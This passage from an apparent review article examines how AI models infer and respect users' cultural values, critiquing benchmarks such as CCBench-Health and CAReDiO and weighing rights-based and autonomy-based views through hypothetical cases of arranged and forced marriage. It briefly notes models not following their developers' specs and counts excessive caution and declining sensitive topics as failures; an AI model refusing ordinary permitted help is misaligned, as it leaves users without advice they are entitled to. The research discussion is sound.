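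Replacing the profile with a conversation cut GPT-5.1's rate from 80.8% to 32.4%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that conversation preserves more of a person's individuality. However, GPT-5.1's answers moved away from the group's without getting closer to the person's. Their correlation with people's own answers fell to 0.539 after conversations about careers and 0.574 after conversations about investments, both lower than with no information. Three of the other six models showed the same pattern.

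The conversation topics may explain this result, because a chat about investments reveals little about someone's religion or parents. GPT-5 also simulated the users from their profiles, so the conversations may have contained few personal clues. The researchers repeated the comparison with 80 real conversations and found that three of four models again moved away from the group's typical answers. That check measured only distance from the group, so it can't show whether the models understood the people better.

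### Guessing from a month of chats

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) used longer conversations with real people. Twenty participants, all in their twenties, chatted with a companion bot for about a month and sent it an average of 159 messages, on topics ranging from rodeos to exam stress. A model then used each person's chats to fill in a 57-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of values, which the participants had also completed themselves.

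The two sets of scores correlated moderately (about 0.58). On a six-point scale, the model's score matched the person's exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Random guesses would come within one point up to half the time, so the second figure is less impressive than it sounds.

The model tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. One would expect these errors from a model with individualist defaults, but the chats may also have contained too little evidence. Only 6.3% of their topics fell under "culture", compared with 23.4% under "people".

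The model also gave low ratings to values that a user hadn't mentioned. One man rated the importance of living in a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the model rated it 2 because he had never brought the subject up. When he read this explanation, he began to agree with it, saying "this one is really true" and that he just didn't think about it. The same mistake could affect advice. A devout user who has only ever asked a chatbot about spreadsheets has given it no evidence of whether prayer matters to them.

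At the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. Yet when participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 preferred the one based on their own questionnaire answers.

### A test with unstated norms

The most ambitious test of this ability is CCBench-Health, which Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) describe in *CCBENCH*. It consists of 60 invented users, ten from each of six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. A collection of cultural health profiles supplied the values and norms for each culture. The researchers decided at random whether each persona held each value, and then calculated its position on every norm:

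norm score = average of the linked values, counting +1 for a value the persona holds and −1 for one it does not

A persona follows a norm if its score for that norm is positive and avoids it if the score is negative. If the score is zero, the persona is neutral and the test ignores the norm. For example, the profile links an Afghan patient's reluctance to ask questions to two values, respect for authority and politeness, and a persona who holds only one of them is neutral. This scoring improves on tests that treat everyone from a country alike, because it allows two Afghan personas to want opposite things.

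Each persona had a history of 18 conversations with an AI, three of them about health or lifestyle. The researchers removed statements such as "I am from Nepal" but kept indirect clues, such as a greeting or a mention of halal food. In one conversation, the persona keeps saying "yes" to show they are listening, even when they don't agree. The personas then asked 52 questions from real health forums, which made 3,120 combinations of persona and question.

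For every norm that a persona followed or avoided, GPT-5.2 wrote a recommendation for how a reply should take it into account. The follow rate is the share of recommendations that a model's replies met for norms the personas follow, and the avoid rate is the same share for norms they avoid. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two:

score = 2 × follow rate × avoid rate / (follow rate + avoid rate)

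A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers. With the earlier conversations, GPT-5.2 had a follow rate of 6.5% and an avoid rate of 51.7%, so its score was

2 × 0.065 × 0.517 / (0.065 + 0.517) = 0.115

An ordinary average would have been 0.291.

| What GPT-5.2 received with the question | Follow rate | Avoid rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5% | 47.3% | 0.065 |
| Earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% | 0.115 |
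| Earlier conversations and an instruction to look for cultural clues | 10.3% | 52.5% | 0.172 |
| The persona's norms, stated outright | 22.2% | 50.9% | 0.309 |

The first score in the table is calculated from the two rates beside it, because the paper's score of 0.036 doesn't match its own figures. The other four models' published scores without context have the same problem. The earlier conversations therefore helped GPT-5.2 less than the published scores suggest.

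### Why the avoid rate flatters the models

GPT-5.2 met 47.3% of the "avoid" recommendations when it had no information about the user. Suppose a persona who does not keep halal asks what to eat with diabetes. A reply that recommends lentils, vegetables and chicken without mentioning religion suits that persona, whether or not the model noticed anything about the user. The same reply would fail a persona who does keep halal and needs to know which chicken to buy.

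Varadarajan and colleagues call the avoid rate "stereotype resistance", though they accept that models do well on it mainly because their usual answers contain few cultural details. The improvement over the first row is the useful figure. Eighteen conversations raised GPT-5.2's avoid rate by 4.4 percentage points and its follow rate by 3. The researchers also found that models adapted less to personas who followed more norms, but this is almost bound to happen when models can score so well by ignoring culture.

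Models have trouble applying a user's norms as well as working them out. Even when given the full list, GPT-5.2 missed more than three quarters of the "follow" recommendations. Some other models became worse at avoiding norms when the norms were stated. DeepSeek-R1's avoid rate fell from 38.2% with no information to 27.7% with the norms stated, and a Llama model's fell from 39.7% to 25.5%. Mentioning a custom in the instructions, even as one the user rejects, may make a model more likely to bring it up, but the researchers did not test this.

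The low follow rates probably make the models look worse than they are. The average Chinese persona follows nearly eight norms, which might include eating warm food when ill and avoiding appointments on dates with a 4 in them. A short, sensible reply about a rash could leave out most of these and still be good advice. Other norms describe habits such as stopping prescribed medicine once symptoms fade, and it is unclear how a responsible reply should accommodate that.

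GPT-5.2 was also used for too many parts of the study. It helped to simulate the earlier conversations, selected the health questions, wrote the recommendations, scored the replies, and was one of the models tested. On a sample of 50 replies, its verdicts agreed with those of two human annotators 64% and 62% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 74% of the time. A coin toss would agree with a yes-or-no verdict half the time, so the paper's description of this scoring as a "robust proxy" is generous. The scoring did not obviously favour GPT-5.2's own replies, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher (0.318) when the norms were stated. But small differences between models mean little when the scoring is this unreliable.

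### When the judge misses the culture

CCBench-Health relies on an LLM judge to assess what suits an Afghan or Nepali user. In *CuBEs*, Ayad and colleagues tested whether such judges' assessments match those of people in different countries. Four models judged the same scenes as the study's 60 annotators, each of whom had read 31 scenes set in their own country.

Claude Opus 4.5 came closest to the majority view in each country, with a weighted kappa of 0.633. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.631 and was much cheaper, so the researchers chose it for their main experiment, where it matched the majority in 67.7% of cases. The models' verdicts varied less between countries than people's did, and tended towards a single moderate opinion.

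Some of those misses reflect disagreement among the annotators. Agreement between people from the same country averaged 0.280, ranging from 0.543 in Nigeria to 0.103 in France. The judges did best where people agreed, and in France there was hardly a common view to match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the scenes and supplied a reason for each possible answer, which may have influenced the annotators.

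In the main experiment, a simulated user tried to draw out six kinds of bad behaviour from 13 models, with no country specified and then in each of the 12 countries. Gemini 3 Flash scored the conversations from 1 (absent) to 10 (strongly present). The largest difference was in Claude Sonnet 4.5's political bias, which scored 8.78 without a country and averaged 2.72 with one. Ayad and colleagues conclude that tests without a cultural setting are a poor guide to how a model behaves around the world.

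That is probably right, but the figures don't show that Claude was less biased abroad. The subject matter changed along with the country, from American conservatives and progressives to issues such as religion and colonial history, and only nine conversations had no country. The harder problem is the judge, Gemini. Claude scored 1.2 for political bias in Egypt, which could mean that it was even-handed about Egyptian politics or that Gemini missed a slant an Egyptian would have seen at once. Only Egyptian readers could settle which, but the annotators had judged a separate set of scenes.

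### The case against fixed categories

Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, think the problem starts earlier, with the idea that culture is a set of facts about a group. Their examples of what researchers collect are that Singaporeans value punctuality, where the Merlion statue stands, and how a country answers a survey question. A developer can train or test a model on such items without ever saying what a culturally suitable answer would be, so in practice an answer counts as suitable if it resembles the benchmark.

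Orlowski and colleagues borrow an example from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. A twitch and a wink are the same movement of the eyelid, but only the wink is a message, and an observer needs the context to tell them apart. A model has a similar problem with the persona who says "yes" without agreeing. In their view, a culturally aligned reply requires a model that represents a suitably limited cultural context and can express layers of meaning, and the reply must respond to what this user has said or implied. It follows that only a particular exchange can be culturally aligned, not a model in general, and that the user is the judge. They want researchers to study real conversations and ask people from different cultures what they thought of the replies.

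CCBench-Health partly addresses this question, because its personas reveal themselves in conversation and may reject their culture's norms. But it scores replies against a fixed list of norms for each culture, and no Afghan or Māori reader judged whether the replies would be welcome.

Other researchers have similar doubts about benchmarks. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026) audits the NormAd benchmark and points out that such tests reduce cultural judgement to a single score or label, which may not measure what its name suggests. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) cites evidence that changing only the style of a prompt can shift a model's opinions as much as specifying a culture does.

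The reply is that nobody can measure anything without categories. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) accepts that surveys, languages and personas capture only part of a culture, but considers them partly unavoidable and still useful as "partial windows". *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) recommends combining several views of culture, for instance as knowledge, as preferences and as something people do in conversation. Orlowski and colleagues also need categories, because someone has to decide where their "limited cultural context" begins and ends. They report no experiment, and closely studying individual conversations would be slow to repeat for every new model.

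Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues defend national averages in *On "Nationology"*. They argue that culture is collective by definition, so averaging over individuals removes noise and reveals a nation's central tendency. This doesn't contradict the finding that most variation lies within countries. Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, distinguish the task of comparing societies from that of comparing individual minds.

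Advice involves both tasks. A developer needs the category "Afghan" to discover that Afghan personas received the least suitable replies in CCBench-Health, with an average score of 0.088. The category is much less useful to a chatbot talking to one Afghan woman about her back, because the chatbot can't tell from it whether she wants her husband involved.

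## When should AI advice follow a user's culture, and when should it not?

Asha and Noor are two hypothetical users. Asha is 27 and lives in Leicester. Her parents have introduced her to a man they would like her to marry. She finds him kind but isn't strongly attracted to him, and she knows her parents will be disappointed, though not angry, if she refuses. Noor is 19. Her parents have also chosen a husband for her, and she has said no twice. Her father now has her passport, and the family flies out for the wedding in three weeks.

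A user who tells a chatbot that her parents have found someone for her to marry, and that she doesn't know what to do, may be facing an arranged marriage or a forced one. The British government's guidance on forced marriage distinguishes the two by consent. In an arranged marriage, the families take the lead but both people are free to refuse. In a forced marriage, at least one of them does not or cannot consent, and someone uses pressure or abuse. The boundary can be hard to find. In a 2009 article on forced marriage in Britain, Sundari Anitha and Aisha Gill describe consent and coercion as two ends of a continuum, with expectation, persuasion, pressure and threats in between. The chatbot therefore needs to ask the user what would happen if she refused.

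Respecting Asha's culture means treating an arranged introduction as an ordinary way to find a husband. She may want to know what to ask at a second meeting, or how to turn the man down without embarrassing the aunt who suggested him. Telling her to wait for romance would be a value mismatch if she doesn't think marriage has to begin with it.

For Noor, a culturally familiar approach could be dangerous. The London woman Kohli describes dealt with her in-laws through her husband's sister, but the British guidance warns professionals against family mediation in forced marriage cases. A relative might tell Noor's father, who might bring the flight forward. She needs a safe way to reach someone outside the family, and she needs to know that an English court can order her parents to hand over her passport. Her culture still matters. If she loves her parents and dreads seeing them in prison, it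 may help to know she can ask for a protection order without asking for a prosecution.

Daniel, a third imaginary user, is 22 and has panic attacks so severe that he hasn't left the house for a month. His parents belong to a church that regards psychiatric treatment as a failure of faith, and they have forbidden him to get it. Daniel wants help, but he shares their religion and depends on them for a home. An AI could respect his faith by suggesting a Christian therapist, or a pastor who might talk to his parents, but it must not hide from him that effective treatments exist.

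### Rights as a limit

One position is that universal rights set limits that no culture can override. Article 16 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) requires the free and full consent of both spouses to marriage. Under UNESCO's declaration on cultural diversity (2001), nobody may use cultural diversity to justify infringing human rights.

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin gave the best-known argument for being suspicious of appeals to culture. *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997) asked whether liberal states should grant minority groups special rights to preserve their customs. Okin pointed out that many customs concern marriage, sex and the home, so these rights affect women most. Much of men's control over women happens in private, and the people who speak for a group are usually its older men. Protecting a group's culture may therefore strengthen its powerful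 members against women, dissenters, gay people and other "minorities within minorities", as political theorists call them. Okin concluded that states should not grant such rights without hearing from the group's less powerful members, especially young women.

Okin's argument about law also applies to AI. If a developer asks community leaders what advice suits their culture, their answer may be closer to Noor's father's view than to Noor's. In a 2002 article, Okin argued that the freedom to leave a group is weak protection, because girls often have too little education or money to leave and could lose everyone they love if they did. Telling Noor or Daniel that adults can move out would be true but not much help.

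The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh replied that Okin judged everyone else by liberal values without defending those values as a universal standard. Parekh also objected to the assumption that women who reject feminist views must be victims of indoctrination. Some may be, but assuming that all of them are denies them the respect that feminists ask for. The legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri, another critic, argued that Muslim women can pursue equality from within Islam.

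Okin's argument is more convincing for Noor, who has refused, and Parekh's for Asha, who is happy for her parents to look for a husband. Parekh did not defend forced marriage either. In 1947, before the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was complete, the American Anthropological Association raised the wider complaint that human rights are Western. That complaint is less persuasive about marriage, because Shaista Ikramullah, a delegate from Pakistan, championed Article 16 as a way to fight child and forced marriage.

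### Starting from the user's stated values

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) offers two reasons to start from what users say they value. People know their own feelings and circumstances better than outsiders do, and a way of life is valuable partly because it is the person's own. Starting there also avoids the need to guess a user's values from their nationality, which chatbots do badly.

In a 1992 article on doctors and patients, Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel described a similar "informative" model, in which the doctor supplies the facts and the patient's values determine the choice. They did not think it was the ideal, partly because patients are often unsure what they value.

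Stated values can also reflect pressure. Noor might write that a good daughter obeys her parents, and a chatbot that took this at face value would help her get used to the wedding. The philosopher Jon Elster compared such preferences to those of the fox in the fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. It is hard for an adviser to allow for this without assuming that every obedient daughter is deceiving herself.

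If Noor's father tells a chatbot that he values family honour above all and asks how to make her agree, advice based only on his values would help him coerce her. Mill would forbid this because it harms someone else, but that limit does not come from the father's values.

### Presenting several legitimate options

An AI system can also describe several reasonable courses of action and let the user choose. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues call a model "Overton pluralistic" if it gives the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable.

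The best argument for this approach is that users don't have to reveal their values, and the model doesn't push millions of people in the same direction. A chatbot could tell Asha that some people in her position ask for more meetings, some accept a good match and expect affection to grow, and others decline. She might recognise her own view among these without having to explain it.

But someone has to decide which options are legitimate. Including "go through with the wedding to avoid conflict" in a list for Noor would treat coercion as a matter of personal preference. Long lists can also overwhelm people. Daniel may need help making one phone call more than he needs five ways to reconcile faith and medicine.

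### Autonomy within relationships

Philosophers of relational autonomy disagree with the idea, which Mill's view can suggest, that people choose best when others leave them alone. *Relational Autonomy* (2000), edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, collects feminist work on how relationships shape a person's ability to choose. Parents, teachers and friends help people work out what they want, but they can also undermine their ability to do so. On this view, Asha may be exercising her autonomy when she asks her mother to assess a man's family, because her mother may notice things that Asha would miss.

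Marina Oshana and Andrea Westlund disagree about how far a person can defer to others and still be autonomous. Oshana holds that autonomy requires real power over one's own life, so a contented woman whose father can always overrule her is not autonomous. Westlund argues that a deferential person can be autonomous if she is ready to answer for her deference when someone questions it.

A chatbot could use Westlund's idea. If Asha wrote that she would marry whomever her father chose, it could ask what she would say to a friend who thought she should decide for herself. She might have a good answer, for example that her father knows her well and has never rushed her. If she replied that she had no choice, the chatbot should ask what she was afraid of.

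The weakness of relational autonomy is that a careless adviser could use it to present obedience as autonomy. Noor's relationships are with the people who are coercing her and, at the moment, taking away her ability to choose.

### What human counsellors do

The code of ethics of the American Counseling Association (ACA) says that counsellors must be aware of their own values and avoid imposing them on clients. They should seek training where they risk doing so, especially if their values are discriminatory or conflict with the client's goals. They should also not refer a client elsewhere solely because of their own values.

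The rule applies to conservative counsellors as well as liberal ones. *Values in the Counseling Profession* discusses Ward v. Wilbanks, which began when a trainee refused on religious grounds to counsel a gay client. By the same reasoning, a counsellor who dislikes arranged marriage should not send Asha away for considering one. A chatbot that declined to discuss her situation because it seemed too sensitive would have much the same effect as sending her away.

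Counselling still rests on values when counsellors avoid imposing their own. The ACA's code (2014) lists autonomy first among the profession's fundamental principles and defines it as fostering a person's right to control the direction of their life. The other principles include avoiding harm and working for people's good. A counsellor can therefore tell Daniel that anxiety is treatable and Noor that nobody is entitled to force her to marry.

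The code also allows counsellors to involve relatives, friends or religious leaders if the client consents and it supports the client's welfare. A sympathetic pastor might help Daniel more than being told his rights would. Contacting Noor's parents could be disastrous for her, and the consent requirement helps protect her from that. American counsellors may break confidentiality to protect a client in serious danger. A chatbot usually can't alert others itself, so it needs to help the user reach someone who can.

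Age also matters. If Daniel were 15, under the code his counsellor should seek his agreement and include him in decisions where appropriate, while balancing his right to choose against his parents' legal rights and responsibilities. Local law would determine whether he could get treatment without their permission.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say

AI companies now publish rules for such situations. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced on 29 October 2026 that the company had reorganised its rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, while care includes following relevant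 social and professional norms. These aims could conflict in Noor's case, because her family's norms require her to obey, and the word "relevant" does not settle whose norms count.

The new Spec gives more specific guidance on users' choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model should point out consequences the user may have overlooked and help them reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made. In Asha's case, the model should not assume that she secretly wants either a love match or to please her parents. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what the model should do in difficult cases.

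In the previous year's edition, OpenAI (2025) told the model to respond to moral questions by presenting laws, social norms and different cultural perspectives without taking a stance, except on violations of fundamental human rights. It gave genocide and slavery as examples of such violations. Forced marriage should count too, since a 1956 UN convention already classes one form of it with practices similar to slavery.

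The same edition included a model answer about the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The answer explained why communities trust jirgas and noted human rights criticisms of some rulings. This is a fair way to describe the institution, but it would be a poor reply to a girl whom a jirga had promised in marriage to end a feud.

OpenAI also does not allow adapting its consumer products to a person or place to override anything above the Spec's weakest defaults, except to comply with the law. Mowshowitz says that these "red line" principles have not changed. In principle, OpenAI could make ChatGPT more formal in one country, but could not drop its firmer protections there just because local custom differed. The legal exception could weaken those protections in countries where the law itself gives families too much power.

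Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to respect users' right to make decisions "within their own life and purview", even if they may harm themselves. They also tell it to consider a user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and to weigh self-determination against other values such as protecting vulnerable groups. The constitution's seven absolute prohibitions cover matters such as weapons of mass destruction and child sexual abuse material, but not coercion within families. Claude would have to work out for itself that it should not give Noor's father the help he wants, although the guidance on harm to others makes that conclusion fairly clear.

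Askell and Carlsmith also count isolating people as a way of harming them and encouraging genuine connection as a way of caring for them, which is a reason not to tell Asha or Daniel to cut off their parents. They allow Claude to answer within a framework that is clear from the context, so it can explain what a tarot card means without endorsing tarot. Claude could likewise explain what Daniel's church teaches about illness without agreeing. But it should be more careful if he planned to rely on prayer alone, because Askell and Carlsmith advise caution where alternatives to medicine could do harm.

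Neither document is evidence that a model behaves as its developer intends. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Anthropic admits something similar about Claude. In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, but the older Claude model that Pourdavood tested was mostly directive about gender and family.

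### Is "respect the user's choice" neutral?

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company values human autonomy and intellectual freedom, and wants to avoid "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But valuing autonomy is itself a moral position. The philosopher Charles Taylor similarly argued in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992) that liberalism cannot claim complete cultural neutrality.

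Cultures differ on which decisions a person should make alone. Writing about medical decisions in 1997, Ruiping Fan contrasted a Western principle of self-determination with an East Asian principle of family-determination. The Western principle gives the patient the final say, while the East Asian one holds that the patient and family should decide together because illness is the family's concern. A chatbot that tells every user the decision is theirs alone favours the Western principle.

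Giving the user the final say isn't neutral, but there is good reason to do it because it leaves room for more ways of living than a rule of deference to the family. Asha can still follow her parents' advice, or even let them choose for her, whereas Noor could not refuse if the rule gave parents the final say.

Developers can make the rule less individualist by changing how a model talks about the decision. In an example from the 2025 Spec, a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, and the recommended reply begins "Only you can decide what's right for you". Asha might take this to mean that her parents' views were an intrusion. A chatbot could instead ask whose opinion she trusts and how each option would affect her family. She would still make the decision, and could give her family's interests as much weight as she liked.

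### Where the positions agree

The four positions lead to similar advice for Asha, Noor and Daniel, though for different reasons.

| Position | Asha | Noor | Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal rights | She may accept or refuse, as long as she is free to do both | Her lack of consent rules out the wedding | He is entitled to seek treatment |
| Stated values | Ask what she wants from marriage | She has said no, so help her avoid it | He wants treatment and his faith, so look for a way to keep both |
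| Several options | Accept, decline or meet again | Offer different routes to safety | Offer different kinds of treatment, with religious support if he wants it |
| Relational autonomy | Let her decide with her parents if she wishes | Find people she trusts outside her parents' control | Find relatives or church members who would support treatment |

None of them supports telling Asha that arranged marriage is wrong or that she owes it to her parents to agree. All of them support opposing Noor's wedding, at least if the adviser believes her refusal and doesn't treat coercion as a legitimate option. Fan's family-determination doesn't support the wedding either, because a family hasn't decided together if the bride has refused.

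Fan and the others differ on Daniel's case. If treatment requires the family's agreement, his parents seem to have a veto. But Fan also assumes that some things are objectively good for a patient, and a ban on effective treatment for severe anxiety would be hard to defend on that basis.

The four positions diverge if Daniel changes his mind. Suppose he writes a week later that he has prayed about it and agrees with his parents. An adviser who follows Daniel's stated values would accept this, and a defender of universal rights would probably add that competent adults may refuse treatment. Oshana would doubt that he is free to choose while his parents control whether he has a home. Westlund would want to hear his reasons.

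A chatbot could ask Daniel whether he would still refuse treatment if his parents had no objection. It should tell him plainly that treatment often works and that he can reconsider later, then leave the decision to him. But if he says he is thinking of killing himself, it should urge him to get emergency help, whatever he or his parents believe about psychiatry.

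## Do cultural guardrails improve the advice?

Cultural guardrails usually raise scores for cultural fit, but nobody has shown that they help people make better decisions. A cultural guardrail is an instruction, data source, check or referral rule meant to keep advice compatible with a user's culture without giving up basic protections. Most tests have measured whether the advice is compatible but not whether it preserves those protections, and LLM judges have done much of the scoring.

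### Telling the model about the user's culture

The simplest guardrail is a sentence in the instructions given to the model before each question, such as "The user is from Poland". It takes almost no effort to add and needs no retraining.

In *CAReDiO*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2026) used a version of this as a baseline for their training method. They told models to answer as a person from a given culture would, then gave them questions about values from real conversations between chatbots and people in many countries. An LLM judge rated the answers from 1 to 5. With the instruction, GPT-5's average rose from 2.19 to 4.52, and that of Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, from 2.10 to 3.36.

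These gains are less impressive than they look. Without the instruction, four models of very different ability all scored between 2.1 and 2.2, probably because their prompts didn't specify whose culture to fit. The instruction also added little knowledge. On a multiple-choice test of cultural facts, GPT-5 improved only from 88.8% to 89.6%, and Google's Gemma 3 did slightly worse.

Answering as a typical Pole is also different from advising one. A user who asks because she disagrees with her family gets little from an answer that imitates the majority view. Longer instructions don't necessarily help either, since GPT-5.2 met fewer than a quarter of the "follow" recommendations in CCBench-Health even when given the full list of a persona's norms.

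### Asking a question first

A chatbot can also ask what the user wants before it advises. It needs to notice that the answer depends on something the user hasn't said, ask about that one thing, and use the reply. Asking makes sense when

chance of guessing wrong × cost of wrong advice > cost of asking

In *How to culturally adapt mental mHealth apps*, Alnaghaimshi, Proeve and colleagues (2026) asked 219 Arabic-speaking migrants in Australia whether they would require their family's consent and support to start and continue therapy. The average answer was 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 1.35, so opinions varied widely around the middle. If a woman from this community asks a chatbot how to start therapy, it can infer almost nothing from her background about whether she wants her family involved. A guess could often be wrong, but the chatbot could find out by asking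 her.

There seems to be no published test of whether such questions make advice fit better, so the case for them rests on reasoning and on what therapists do. The questions can themselves stereotype users, for example if a chatbot asks about family honour only when a user has an Arabic name. A frightened user may give the answer her family expects, particularly if someone else can read her phone.

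### Examples written by experts

Developers can show a model how local professionals answer similar questions. *Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) tested this for counselling in Bangla. Its 625 cases came from Facebook groups, a Bangladeshi television programme and student questionnaires. Two clinical psychologists wrote replies to 188 of them, and three models answered most of the rest.

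The method, called the Role-Playing Reflective Chain-of-Thought Advisory Framework (RP-RCAF), uses a prompt that contains instructions to act as a compassionate adviser and some of the psychologists' replies as examples. The model works through the user's feelings and circumstances in intermediate steps before it writes its answer. The prompt also includes instructions not to diagnose or prescribe, and to suggest professional help when someone is at risk.

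Grok 4 acted as the LLM judge and scored each reply from 1 to 5 on empathy, cultural appropriateness, clarity and safety. The cultural scores were:

| Prompt | GPT-4o mini | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Experts' examples only | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Full RP-RCAF | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

At least half of each model's gain came with the examples alone. The psychologists' replies averaged 4.6, but the psychologists answered different cases, so the remaining gap between them and the models is approximate. The gap was widest for GPT-4o mini on self-destructive thoughts, where the model scored 3.1 and the psychologists 4.8.

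Psychologists who did not know Grok's scores also rated the models' replies. Their agreement with Grok on cultural appropriateness was moderate overall (an intraclass correlation of 0.66, where 1 is perfect), but only 0.52 for self-destructive thoughts and 0.55 for sexual abuse. Grok was therefore least reliable as a judge in the cases where a bad reply could do the most damage. The cases came from real people, but those people did not rate the replies, and each exchange ended after one answer.

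Another weakness is that Grok's check accepted a reply if its four scores averaged at least 4. A reply with 5 for empathy, culture and clarity but 1 for safety would average exactly 4 and pass. Psychologists reviewed the accepted replies in this study, but an app that answers in seconds would have no such review.

Averaging is risky because fitting a culture and protecting the user can conflict. In one of the cases, a man gropes a young woman in a crowded street and mocks her sari. She writes that society blames women for what they wear, and that she was too ashamed to speak. A good reply has to show an understanding of why she is ashamed without implying that she should be. If the experts who supply the examples share the prejudice, the model will probably learn it too.

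### Adapting the material in advance

AI can also adapt material before any client sees it, which gives a professional time to check the result. In *Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques*, Demetry, Carlbring and Andersson (2026) compared an AI's culturally adapted Arabic versions of two Swedish therapy texts with a human psychologist's. One text explained gradual exposure to feared situations, and the other how to notice automatic thoughts.

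The AI and the psychologist worked from the same checklist, which included language, metaphors, goals and social context. The psychologist, who had a Syrian background and experience of cultural adaptation, needed four and a half hours. Then 128 Arabic-speaking migrants and refugees, mostly in Sweden, Denmark and Germany, each read two texts without knowing who or what had written them.

The first text people read scored an average of 18.5 for cultural relevance, on a scale from 5 to 25, if AI had adapted it and 16.4 if the psychologist had. This difference was statistically significant, but it nearly disappeared for the second text (18.2 and 17.9). There was no clear difference in how acceptable people found the texts.

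Because the raters belonged to the intended audience, their ratings are better evidence than an LLM judge's score. It is reasonable to conclude that AI can produce a draft about as good as one psychologist's. But the trial didn't include a plain translation for comparison, so it can't show that either adaptation improved the original. The raters also weren't patients and didn't try the exercises.

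One psychologist can't represent all Arabic speakers. The raters came from more than a dozen countries, and about a third were children of immigrants or refugees. A phrase that sounds natural in Damascus may not suit someone born in Malmö to Moroccan parents.

### Looking things up in vetted sources

In retrieval, a developer assembles a collection of documents, such as tenancy laws or religious rulings. When a user asks a question, software finds the most relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers from those. This should help most with framework mismatches, where there is a rule to find. It helps less with questions such as how frankly a son should speak to his mother.

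The closest thing to a test is a comparison of the Islamic assistant Ansari with GPT-5 on IslamicLegalBench, which had mixed results. An expert supplied the answer key, and no ordinary users took part. The two systems also run on different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of retrieving documents. A fairer test would give the same model the same questions with and without the documents.

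Scholars judged the answers to religious questions little better when the questions were stripped of emotion, so missing knowledge seems to be part of the problem. But whoever chooses the documents a system draws on gains authority over its answers, as with chatbots built for one faith. An old collection is also dangerous, because a citation can lend currency to an outdated rule, such as the classical one on triple talaq.

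### Further training on cultural data

Further training changes the model itself. Yao and colleagues built their training data without asking people for it. For each culture, a model plays 15 ordinary people, three cultural experts and three cross-cultural researchers, and writes several answers to a question. Each simulated person then scores an answer by how strongly it points to the culture:

score = log P(culture | question, answer) − log P(culture | question)

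Suppose a simulated rater puts the chance that a question concerns China at 20% before reading the answer and 80% after. The score is log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4. The method averages these scores, adds a bonus for answers that differ from those of other cultures, rewrites the question to bring out the difference, and repeats. The researchers then trained models on up to 1,000 of the resulting examples per culture.

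On the questions from real conversations, the LLM judge's ratings were:

| Model | Told the culture | Trained with CAReDiO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.36 | 3.87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.57 | 4.63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.27 | 4.34 |

Training clearly helped the small model, but it helped the larger ones little more than adding a sentence to the prompt did. In a separate check, annotators from the United States, China, Japan and Poland, three from each country, preferred the trained Qwen model's answers to the alternatives. However, they were rating how well each answer matched their culture's consensus, and they had not asked the questions themselves.

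The scoring formula also rewards stereotypes. An answer that sounds unmistakably Chinese scores higher than one that most Chinese people, but also most Germans, would give. The simulated raters share the model's preconceptions, so their agreement is weak evidence of what real people think. Yao and colleagues count it as a success that their data links China to filial piety and the United States to inclusiveness and diversity. Many Chinese and American users would recognise those values, but a model trained to emphasise them may bring up filial piety with a Chinese student who only wants help choosing a course.

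*AlignCultura* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared seven models on English questions about culture, using automated judges to look for four errors: stereotyping, treating a culture as uniform, excessive caution, and applying norms in the wrong setting. CulturePark, a model with cultural training, stereotyped in 10.9% of its answers, compared with 19.6% for the general model Qwen3-8B. But 36.4% of CulturePark's answers contained at least one of the four errors.

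These are different models, so the comparison can't show what cultural training changed. Yao and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they trained the same Qwen2.5-7B model on CulturePark's data. After that training, it averaged 56.6 across their tests, lower than the 59.4 it averaged when they only named the culture in the prompt.

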